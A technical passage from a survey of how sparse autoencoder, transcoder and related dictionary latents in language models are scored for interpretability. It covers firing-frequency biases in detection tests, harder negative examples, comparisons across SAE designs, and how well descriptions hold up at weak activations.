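These latents are typically a tiny share of the dictionary but a large share of the latents active on each token. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, 0.03% is about 20. If each is active on at least 90% of tokens, about 18 of them are active on an average token. At an L0 of 50, that would be more than a third of the active latents a reader sees when inspecting a token, yet they would barely affect an average over the dictionary.

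*Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, treats too many frequently firing latents as a bad sign because they are likely to be uninterpretable. Its target is for less than 2% of latents to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. A sparse dictionary meets this target easily because the firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active per token. If L0 is 50, at most 500 latents can fire on more than a tenth of tokens, or about 1.5% of the 32,768 latents in the smaller Llama Scope SAEs.

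Whether latents that fire often score badly depends on the test. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an automatic method that describes a latent by short token patterns with wildcards, then measured the precision and recall of those patterns. Dictionaries with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active per token, scored as easy to explain. Their average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and a pattern that matches almost anything will be right most of the time. The paper notes that these dense patterns are trivial to explain, so a high score here is weak evidence that a reader learns anything from the explanation.

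*From What to How* (2025) studied an SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that components that fire more often tend to be clearer, contrary to the common assumption that sparsity helps. But it measured clarity using only each component's 20 most activating images. A component that fires on many images has more candidates for its top 20, so these may look alike even when the images that activate it more weakly don't.

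### Latents that almost never fire

A scoring pipeline needs some examples to describe a unit and others to test the description. Collecting $n$ activations of a unit with firing frequency $f$ takes about $n/f$ tokens of text. Two hundred activations take 200,000 tokens if the unit fires once in a thousand tokens, 10 million if it fires once in 50,000, and 200 million if it fires once in a million.

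In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues collected, 30% of the latents in the wider dictionary fired at most 200 times, compared with about 10% in the 16,000-latent dictionary. The average latent in the wider dictionary should fire about 3,800 times in that much text, so those 30% fire less than a nineteenth as often as average.

Other pipelines use different cut-offs for which latents they score. Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 latents per dictionary on activations from 2 million tokens, leaving out only dead latents. Tian and colleagues require 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and drop a latent if more than a tenth of its examples no longer activate it when shortened to a snippet. These two rules removed 35% of latents on average in dictionaries with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, they removed 51% at 65,000 latents and 79% at a million.

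Filtering alone can therefore create a width effect. As a worst case, suppose that Paulo and colleagues' medians leave out every latent with fewer than about 200 activations, and that all of these would have scored below the rest. The median over the whole 131,000-latent dictionary would then be the 29th percentile of the remaining latents, or about 0.68 on fuzzing. For the 16,000-latent dictionary it would be the 44th percentile, or about 0.71, so the narrower dictionary would have the higher median.

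The worst case is probably too pessimistic. When Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, the share of latents in the wider dictionary that fired fewer than 200 times halved to 15%. With the additional latents available for scoring, the median detection score was 0.76, compared with 0.74 on the original text. Many of the missing latents seem to respond to kinds of text that the first sample lacked. This is less reassuring for million-latent dictionaries, where far more latents drop out.

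*Llama Scope* uses a shorter test to monitor training, counting latents that don't fire in 100,000 tokens, and treats about 10% as satisfactory. This count includes both failed latents and working ones that rarely fire. A working latent that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not firing during the test.

### Why random negatives favour rare units

Detection tests use random snippets as their inactive examples, and how hard these are depends on how often the unit fires. If a unit fires independently on each token with frequency $f$, the chance that a random 32-token snippet contains at least one firing is

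$$1 - (1 - f)^{32}$$

A unit active on 0.1% of tokens fires in 3.2% of random snippets, so almost any random snippet can serve as a negative example. A unit active on 20% of tokens fires in more than 99.9% of them, leaving only about one in 1,260 without activity. These few are unusual, such as lists of numbers or text in another language.

The same formula applies to an imperfect description. Suppose a description fits every token on which the unit fires and an equal number on which it doesn't, so it is twice as broad as it should be. Suppose also that the scorer applies it without error to 100 activating and 100 silent snippets. Each token in a silent snippet fits the description with probability $f/(1-f)$, and the scorer wrongly marks the snippet as active if any token fits.

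| Firing frequency | Random 32-token snippets with a firing | Detection score of the too-broad description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.998 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 0.86 |
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 0.59 |
| 1 in 5 | 99.9% | 0.50 |

The description is equally wrong in every row, since half of the tokens it covers don't activate the unit, but it scores nearly perfectly for a rare latent and at chance for a unit that fires as often as many neurons do. Real firings cluster in particular passages, so at a given frequency they appear in fewer snippets than the table assumes. The score would still fall as firing frequency rises, but the drop would come at somewhat higher frequencies.

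A high detection score for a rare latent is also weaker evidence that its explanation would pick out activating snippets in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer marks 90% of activating snippets and 10% of silent ones as active, for a score of 0.9. If the latent fires on one token in 10,000, only about 3% of the ordinary snippets marked as active would actually activate it. For a unit that fires on one token in 20, the figure would be 97%. Bricken and colleagues found the same problem in their one-layer model, where many latents' correlation scores fell almost to zero once random text was given its natural weight.

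SAEBench's scorer has a further dependence on frequency because it doesn't require its ten random passages to be silent. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the scorer counts a 21-token window as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its peak activation anywhere inside. If a random window is active with probability $w$, always answering "inactive" scores less than the 0.71 it gets when all ten are silent:

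$$\frac{10\,(1 - w)}{14}$$

The average score available without reading a latent's description rises with dictionary width and falls with L0, as measured scores tend to do. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, this average is 0.71 at an L0 of 20 and 0.52 at an L0 of 1,000. At a fixed L0 of 80, it is 0.47 with 4,096 latents and 0.70 with 65,536.

Part of the gain from width may therefore come from how the test is built. I don't think this fully explains the SAEBench trends, because most latents fire much less than the average, so the typical latent's starting point moves less than these figures suggest, and an actual scorer doesn't give the same answer every time. Comparing latents that fire equally often in a narrow and a wide dictionary would show how much of the gain remains.

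### Harder negatives

The remedy is to use inactive snippets that resemble the active ones. According to Paulo and colleagues, random inactive snippets can't show whether a latent fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because they rarely contain the word. They suggest choosing inactive snippets from text that activates latents with similar decoder directions. Feature splitting should produce many such latents. They also cite earlier work which found that many descriptions don't distinguish between very similar latents.

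A shallow cue can be enough to match a language-model judge when the negative examples don't rule it out. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. They showed a language model five stretches of protein, four of which activated a latent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. They recommend odd ones out that match the other examples in amino acid, so that the judge has to recognise the context. The equivalent for a language model would be a snippet that contains the same word in a different setting.

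*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that scores each latent separately on random and harder negatives. For each latent, it uses up to 50 activating snippets, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder inactive ones, on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks an activating snippet above an inactive one. The gap between the two scores indicates how much of a latent's score depends on easy negatives.

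If a scorer recognises every activating snippet, its detection score is $1 - h/2$, where $h$ is the share of negatives that also fit the description. An exactly right description fits no negatives, so harder negatives don't lower its score. For the rarest latent in the table, $h$ was 0.3% with random negatives, which gives a score of 0.998. If half of the harder negatives fit the description, the score drops to 0.75, and if all of them do, to 0.5.

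*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) is concerned with many latents sharing one description. In the annotations it examines, 101 latents belong to the cluster for "plural nouns". It proposes a discrimination score, computed in these steps:

1. Find the latents whose activations overlap most with those of the latent under test.
2. For each of these neighbours, sample pairs of snippets, one for the latent under test and one for its neighbour.
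3. Have a judge rate how well the description fits each snippet.
4. Count how often the right snippet gets the higher rating.

If a description fits a latent and its neighbour equally well, the judge has no basis for choosing between them, so the description scores at chance or below.

The same paper offers a correction that takes less compute, dividing the detection score by the number of latents that share the description. This seems too crude. If two latents shared a description that scored 0.9, the corrected score would be 0.45, which is lower than a random description would typically score without the correction. This would happen even if the latents were near-duplicates and the description was accurate for both.

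Harder negatives can also make dictionaries difficult to compare. Splitting gives each latent closer neighbours in a wider dictionary, which makes the test harder. Absorption adds snippets that fit a description but don't activate the latent, so the score penalises the description for a fault in the latent. Neurons have no close neighbours of this kind unless researchers choose them in some other way. A common pool of negatives, such as snippets that contain the same words as the activating ones, would make scores easier to compare between dictionaries and between latents and neurons.

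## Scores across kinds of sparse dictionary

Since 2023, researchers have changed nearly every part of the basic SAE, including how training enforces sparsity, how the encoder works, and which activations the dictionary reads and predicts. SAEs that differ only in how they enforce sparsity get similar explanation scores. The differences are larger for SAEs with a more powerful encoder and for transcoders, though the design may not explain all of the difference in either case.

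### Six ways to enforce sparsity

The original ReLU SAE penalises the sum of the latents' activations, which makes those activations too weak. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single latent that should reproduce the value 1. If its activation is $f$ and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

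which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the latent activates at half the correct strength. Later designs reduce or avoid this bias:

- A Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to set their strength. The penalty applies only to the first part.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. It penalises the number of active latents instead of their sum.
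- A TopK SAE keeps the K most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE makes this selection across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than K active latents and others fewer.
- A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. Each has to reconstruct the activations by itself, which pushes the smallest towards broad concepts.

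Most of these designs aim for better reconstruction at a given L0. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well. Researchers tested whether such improvements made latents harder to describe.

### JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs score about the same

Expert raters in a double-blind study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues found Gated latents about as interpretable as ReLU latents, but the study was too small to tell which were better. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports larger tests on Gemma 2 9B, which produced the ratings and simulation scores in *Gemma Scope*.

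All the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens. They covered the residual stream, the MLP output and the output of the attention block (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) at layers 9, 20 and 31. For each site, layer and design, the researchers picked the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, 81 in total. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing the design. They saw examples from the latent's whole activation range and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was mostly monosemantic. The answers were distributed similarly for all three designs.

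The study has 135 ratings per design. If 60% of the answers were "yes", the standard error of the difference between two designs would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{135}} \approx 0.06$$

so it could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

The automated test was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash wrote the descriptions and simulated the activations. JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher mean correlation than Gated latents, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. With about 50,000 latents per design, the small difference is probably real, but it may not come from the design, because the comparison pools SAEs with very different L0 values. A randomly initialised SAE scored much lower, so the test can detect large differences.

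Gemini Flash simulated activations on the same snippets it had used to write the descriptions, this time without the true values. A description that just listed words from those snippets could score well, so the test wouldn't show whether one design's descriptions generalised worse than another's.

Other comparisons give similar results. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated scores often separate SAE designs poorly. In their own benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures at typical L0 values, but those measures concern how cleanly latents capture and separate concepts. *CE-Bench* (2025), which uses its own interpretability score, ranks TopK SAEs and p-anneal SAEs (whose penalty gradually changes shape during training) highest, in line with SAEBench. This agreement is weaker evidence because the *CE-Bench* score includes a sparsity term whose weight the researchers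 tuned to match existing results.

L0, the number of active latents, seems to matter more than the method of enforcing it. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to have lower detection scores with 128 active latents than with 32. A "hierarchical" SAE, trained for every L0 up to 128 at once, scored almost the same at both settings. Part of the drop may come from the test, because the study used SAEBench's scorer, on which the score achievable without reading a description falls as L0 rises. But that would also have lowered the hierarchical SAE's score, which suggests that the training objective made some difference.

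### Encoders with a hidden layer

All of these SAEs compute each latent from a single weighted sum of the input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder can't always find the right activations, even when only one answer is possible.

A case with three latents in two dimensions shows why. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be directions of length 1 at 120° to each other, so that they add up to zero, and suppose that at most two latents are active at once. Each point in the plane then has exactly one correct set of activations. Latent 1 should have an activation of 1 on both $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$. While a latent is active, its value is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, so it must also equal 1 halfway between those two points:

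$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_3) = d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_2 + d_3) = \tfrac{1}{2} d_1$$

The correct activation at that point is 1/2, so no choice of weights gets all three points right.

Sparse coding avoids the problem by solving a separate optimisation for each input, which takes much more compute. On synthetic data where the true activations are known, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding's activations matched them more than 10% better than an SAE's did. An encoder with a hidden layer (an MLP encoder) is a compromise that takes less compute than sparse coding.

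They then compared the three approaches on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, training each dictionary of 16,896 latents on 406 million tokens. GPT-4o described 500 random latents from each dictionary, based on the ten tokens that activated the latent most and the next tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. A second instance of GPT-4o used each description to pick out the activating examples from a set of at least five activating and five inactive ones. The median F1 was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding.

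The baseline F1 of 0.6 for the typical SAE latent is very low. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, a scorer that ignored the description and marked everything as active would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. SAE latents scored well above chance in most other studies, so this SAE may have been poor or the pipeline may not have suited it. O'Neill and colleagues used the older ReLU design and say that newer SAEs should be tested too.

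The MLP encoder also left 22% of its latents dead, compared with 11% for the SAE, and had a slightly lower L0 (31 against 36). For its significance test, the paper reports a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, which measures how much groups differ in rank. That statistic can't exceed the number of scores minus one, which is 1,499 for 500 latents from each of three methods. Either the test used more observations than the paper describes or the number is wrong.

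Bricken and colleagues preferred simple encoders because a powerful one might compute properties that the language model itself never uses. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a transformer's activations result from many rounds of computation, so there is little reason to expect a single weighted sum to be enough. Explanation scores, such as an F1 of 0.83, can't settle this disagreement, because a description can fit a latent's activity equally well whether the property comes from the model or from the encoder.

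### Transcoders and skip transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output reads that output, $y$, and reconstructs it:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder reads the MLP's input, $x$, and predicts the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Each transcoder latent describes part of what the MLP does. Its row in $W_1$ gives the input pattern that activates it, and its column in $W_2$ gives what it adds to the output.

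As long as the same K latents are active, a transcoder's output can vary in at most K directions. A real MLP's output usually varies in many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, address this with a skip transcoder, which adds a matrix that maps the input directly to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2$$

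The skip transcoder starts training with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the MLP's average output, so at first it predicts that average for every token.

They trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. All the dictionaries used TopK and were trained on 8 billion tokens. For detection and fuzzing they reused the pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. They scored about 500 latents per dictionary, using half as many test snippets for each latent (50 activating and 50 inactive). Simulation scores cover only 50 latents and use only the activating snippets.

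| Model, width and K | Fuzzing: SAE / skip transcoder | Detection: SAE / skip transcoder | Simulation: SAE / skip transcoder | Increase in model's loss: SAE / skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, K = 32 | 0.746 / 0.864 | 0.702 / 0.809 | 0.28 / 0.47 | 1.10% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, K = 64 | 0.718 / 0.869 | 0.672 / 0.811 | 0.30 / 0.42 | 0.79% / 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 65,536, K = 32 | 0.784 / 0.895 | 0.727 / 0.838 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.49% / 0.43% |
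| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072, K = 32 | 0.772 / 0.857 | 0.717 / 0.794 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 1.50% / 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072, K = 32 | 0.805 / 0.846 | 0.758 / 0.796 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 1.60% / 0.53% |

The last column shows how much worse the language model predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure in every row. Their scores also varied less from latent to latent, the scorer produced fewer false positives, and the descriptions held up better on weak activations.

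The fuzzing gap is smaller in Gemma 2 2B (0.04) than in Pythia-160M (0.12 or 0.15). If scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 latents is about 0.009, so even the Gemma gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulation gap in Gemma is less certain because it was measured on only 50 latents per group.

Plain transcoders in Pythia-160M scored 0.854 on fuzzing and 0.787 on detection at K = 32, nearly as high as skip transcoders. The skip connection therefore contributes little to interpretability. It mainly helps with accuracy, since the plain transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did.

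The advantage is less consistent on SAEBench. Skip transcoders explained more of the variance in the MLP's output than SAEs in every layer tested. In Gemma 2 2B, they explained 67% to 82%, compared with 17% to 22% for the SAEs, so the SAEs were a weak baseline there. The two were similar overall on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents identify a labelled concept such as sentiment, though SAEs did better in all three Gemma layers for which the paper gives both figures. Skip transcoders had more absorption in 11 of the 18 layers across the three models, but the error margins are so wide that the difference may not be meaningful.

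The higher variance explained by skip transcoders also needs careful interpretation, because the matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ contributes on every token but isn't a latent, so it doesn't count towards K and has no description. A reader who understood every latent would still be missing that part of the computation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose leave the analysis of the skip connection to future work and don't report how much variance it explains by itself.

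### Why transcoder latents score higher

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose attribute transcoders' advantage to the training objective, since an SAE compresses activations while a transcoder models what the MLP does. A geometric argument from O'Neill and colleagues suggests a more specific reason. A typical MLP has more neurons than its output has dimensions, so an SAE has to work backwards from a compressed vector, which a simple encoder can't always do. A transcoder reads the MLP's input, from which each neuron computes its value with a weighted sum and a nonlinear function. A simple encoder is much better suited to that computation, which could give the transcoder's latents cleaner activations.

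Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested something close to this on a model whose units are known. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active per token. GPT-4o mini's descriptions of these neurons reached a detection accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary transformer with the same loss. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third MLP layer, with 8,192 latents and K = 8 for both, and compared the learned directions $r_j$ with the vectors $u_i$ that the $N$ neurons really add to the output:

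$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.010 against the SAE's 0.038. The ranking was the same with K = 4 and K = 16, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

This supports the idea that reading the input helps, but the test favours the transcoder. The model's MLP keeps the K most active of 8,192 units, each a weighted sum of the input passed through a ReLU. A transcoder has almost exactly the same formula, so it could in principle copy the MLP perfectly. An ordinary MLP has many active neurons, so a transcoder with a small K cannot copy it this way.

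Differences in how often latents fire may also contribute to the higher scores. The feature-density plots in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* show that transcoders have fewer very frequent latents than SAEs and more rare ones. Detection tests with random inactive snippets favour rare latents, so part of the gap could come from the test. But the paper describes the density difference as small, and it would take a large difference to produce a gap of 0.15.

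The comparison also covers only SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In the earlier study by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, residual-stream SAEs scored slightly higher than MLP-output SAEs. A transcoder also reads the residual stream, so a residual-stream SAE at the same layer would be a useful second baseline. If it scored nearly as well as the transcoder, where latents read their input would matter more than the objective.

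The evidence since then is indirect. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites the result as its reason for using skip transcoders. Its fuzzing scores compare skip transcoders with on-or-off latents to ordinary skip transcoders on the small model SmolLM2-135M, so they don't test the claim about SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs, but they measured how well each recovers known directions, not how well descriptions predict its latents. A replication with explanation scores would ideally use harder inactive snippets and larger models, where the advantage seems to be smaller.

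### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders change how many layers a latent covers. In the basic version, each latent reads the activations $x^\ell$ of several layers at once and helps reconstruct all of them:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_E^\ell\, x^\ell + b_E\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = W_D^\ell\, h + b_D^\ell$$

One latent can then represent something that persists through many layers, whereas separate SAEs would each have their own copy. The same formula works for two different models if $\ell$ indexes the model.

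A cross-layer transcoder is the corresponding version for predicting MLP outputs. Each latent reads the input of one layer's MLP and can contribute to the output of that MLP and every later one. If $h^m$ stands for the latents that read layer $m$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{m \le \ell} W_D^{m \to \ell}\, h^m + b^\ell$$

Few explanation scores exist for either design. Neither SAEBench, which covers seven designs, nor the comparison by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose includes either one. Detection and fuzzing would work on crosscoders without changes, because a crosscoder latent has a single activation on each token however many layers it reads.

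Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* without scoring written descriptions. They used the sort evaluation and a contrastive test, in which a model sees a latent's activating examples and decides which of two similar prompts activates it. Neither test's accuracy is directly comparable to a detection score. Two latents drawn at random from a very large dictionary rarely have much in common, so a model may sort their examples correctly even if it can't identify exactly what either responds to. The similar prompts make the contrastive test stricter.

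### Sparse connections and groups of neurons

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept ordinary SAE latents and changed how they connect. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty that pushes each output latent to depend on few input latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

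$J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output latent $i$ changes as input latent $j$ changes, and $k$ is the number of active latents per token in each SAE. With $k = 32$, at most 1,024 entries of $J$ are non-zero on any token.

On the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410M, SAEs trained with an extra constraint that made their connections far sparser had fuzzing scores very similar to those of standard SAEs. The constraint did not make latents harder to describe, but the scores also don't reflect the sparser connections that the method was built to produce.

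Farnik and colleagues argue that Jacobian SAEs can't yet be meaningfully compared with transcoders quantitatively, because a transcoder latent identifies a computation in the MLP while a Jacobian SAE links particular inputs to particular outputs. This seems too strong for explanation scores, which require only a latent's activations and a description. Comparing those scores would be valid, but it would leave out the connections between inputs and outputs.

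Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build directions out of neurons without training an autoencoder. They put the activations of an MLP's neurons over a body of text into a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and factorise it:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and the matching row of $Y$ records how strongly that group is present on each token. To keep the groups small, the researchers set all but the largest entries in each column of $Z$ to zero. They used only 100 to 400 groups per layer.

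Their test differs from detection and fuzzing. GPT-4o mini describes a group from the text on which it is most active, then writes five sentences that express the description and five neutral ones. The score is

$$S = \log \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{activating}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{neutral}}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average, over sentences, of the highest cosine similarity between the group's direction and the activations on any token. A score above 0 means that the direction fits the described text better than neutral text.

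More than 75% of the groups scored above 0 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They generally scored at least as high as public SAEs trained on the MLP outputs, and higher than SAEs of the same size trained on the same text. The comparison with public SAEs is hard to interpret because a hundred groups probably capture the most prominent patterns in the text, while an SAE with many thousands of latents includes many rare ones. The SAE descriptions also came from Neuronpedia, a public website of latent descriptions, rather than from the prompt used for the groups. Cosine similarity also ignores the threshold each SAE latent uses to silence weak matches.

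The groups of neurons did better than SAEs of equal size, which is a fairer comparison on capacity and text. But an SAE with 100 latents is far narrower than those people normally use, so this result is only weak evidence of how groups of neurons would compare with SAEs of the usual width.

### Ranking designs when width, L0 and training text differ

How much these comparisons say about design depends on what the researchers kept the same.

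| Comparison | Width | L0 | Training text | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs | Same | Similar for human ratings, pooled for simulation | Same | Training loss |
| MLP encoder and standard SAE | Same | 31 and 36 | Same | Share of dead latents |
| Skip transcoder and MLP-output SAE | Same | Same | Same | Input site, extra matrix outside L0 |
| Jacobian and standard SAEs | Same | Same | Same | Penalty on connections |
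| Neuron groups and public SAEs | 100 to 400, against thousands | Not comparable | Different | Source of descriptions |

Even modest differences in L0 could hide a real difference between designs or create a false one. If scores fell by 0.03 each time L0 doubled, whatever the design, a group of SAEs with an average L0 of 60 would score 0.03 higher than an equally good group with an average of 120. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise training several dictionaries of each design at L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way. They also warn against using their own chart of scores by width to rank designs, because it averages over different mixes of L0.

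Comparing designs at equal L0 is also inconclusive, because designs with the same L0 reconstruct activations with different accuracy. Suppose two designs score the same at every L0, but one needs only half as many active latents to reach a given reconstruction error. If sparser dictionaries are easier to describe, that design scores higher when the two are compared at equal reconstruction error. Gated and ReLU SAEs may be in roughly this position, so a finding that they are "similarly interpretable" may depend on whether the researchers matched L0 or reconstruction error.

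Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose plot the explanation score against the increase in the model's loss for several values of K, which shows the trade-off between the two. On Pythia-160M, skip transcoders scored higher than MLP-output SAEs and raised the loss less at all three widths tested, from 32,768 to 131,072 latents. JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs differ so little in explanation score that the choice between them rests mainly on reconstruction, where JumpReLU did as well as or better than the other two at a given L0.

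## Descriptions at peak and at weak activation

Each score so far is an average over snippets that activate a unit at very different strengths. Some researchers have split each unit's activations into bands by strength and scored each band separately. They find that descriptions score higher on strong activations than on weak ones, and that the gap is larger for neurons than for transcoder latents. Testing only the strongest examples therefore makes neurons and transcoder latents look more alike than they are.

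### How much of a unit's activity is near its peak

Very few of a unit's activations come close to its maximum. As an illustration, suppose that a latent's non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and larger ones are progressively rarer. The largest of 1,000 activations would be about seven times the average, and only about 3% of them would exceed half the maximum. The strongest fraction $p$ of the activations would make up a share

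$$p\,(1 - \ln p)$$

of the latent's summed activation, which measures how much the latent adds to the reconstruction over all tokens.

| Activations | Share of summed activation |
|---|---|
| Strongest 1% | 6% |
| Strongest 10% | 33% |
| Strongest 50% | 85% |

A description that fits only the strongest tenth of activations would miss 90% of them and two-thirds of the latent's total contribution. One that fails only on the weakest half would miss half the activations but only 15% of the contribution. Real distributions vary, and TopK and JumpReLU SAEs set many of the weakest activations to zero.

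The top examples cover only a small part of a unit's activity, especially for neurons. The average latent in Gemma's 131,000-latent SAE fires about 3,800 times in 10 million tokens, so the 40 strongest snippets cover about 1% of its activations. A neuron that is active on half of all tokens fires 5 million times in the same text, so its 40 strongest snippets cover less than 0.001% of its activations.

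### Ratings at each activation level

Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal steps from zero to its maximum, and Adam Jermyn blindly rated slices drawn from these steps. Slices from higher steps fitted his interpretations better. He rated only two or three slices per unit, so the ratings show an average trend but not how the fit changes with activation strength for a single unit.

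Equal steps also give strong activations a lot of weight. In the exponential example with 1,000 activations, the lowest step would contain 47% of them and the highest only about two activations. Later studies mostly use deciles, which each hold a tenth of the activations, so their averages depend much more on ordinary, weaker activations.

Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in a latent for Hebrew, a script they could identify by its characters. Strong activations were highly specific to Hebrew, apart from shared characters such as spaces, while weak activations also occurred on other scripts.

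They suggest that a latent may point at a slight angle to the direction it should have learned. Suppose the latent is tilted 20° towards the direction of an unrelated property, and neither property exceeds a strength of 10. Text with the right property gives an activation of at most $10\cos 20° \approx 9.4$, and text with the unrelated one gives at most $10\sin 20° \approx 3.4$. All activations above 3.4 involve the right property, but weaker ones can come from either. If the unrelated property is much more common, most weak activations will come from it, even though the top examples look perfect.

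Templeton and colleagues measured specificity at different activation levels for four Claude 3 Sonnet latents, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations of each on the 0-to-3 scale. It rated the text behind strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and its ratings fell as the activations weakened. For example, the bridge latent responds weakly to other bridges and monuments, and the transit latent responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

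The researchers picked these four because their meanings were straightforward, so the fall may be steeper for a typical latent. They suggest several possible causes. Activation strength might reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, Sonnet's own overlapping directions might interfere, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low strengths. Weak activations would be informative under the first two explanations, but would be noise if they came from interference.

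Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about low specificity at weak activations. They observed that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error, and argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That argument holds for any single token, but weaker activations add up over a body of text. In the exponential example, activations below half the maximum make up about 86% of the total.

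### Which examples the explainer sees

Descriptions may score badly on weak activations because the explainer was given no weakly activating examples. To test this, Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B describe more than 500 Gemma 2 9B latents from snippets chosen in three ways. They tested each description on snippets from all ten activation deciles and on snippets that did not activate the latent.

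| Snippets shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing | Median detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random, from the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Random and quantile sampling gave nearly the same result, as expected, since a random sample contains roughly equal numbers from each decile. Descriptions based on the strongest snippets scored slightly worse on both tests.

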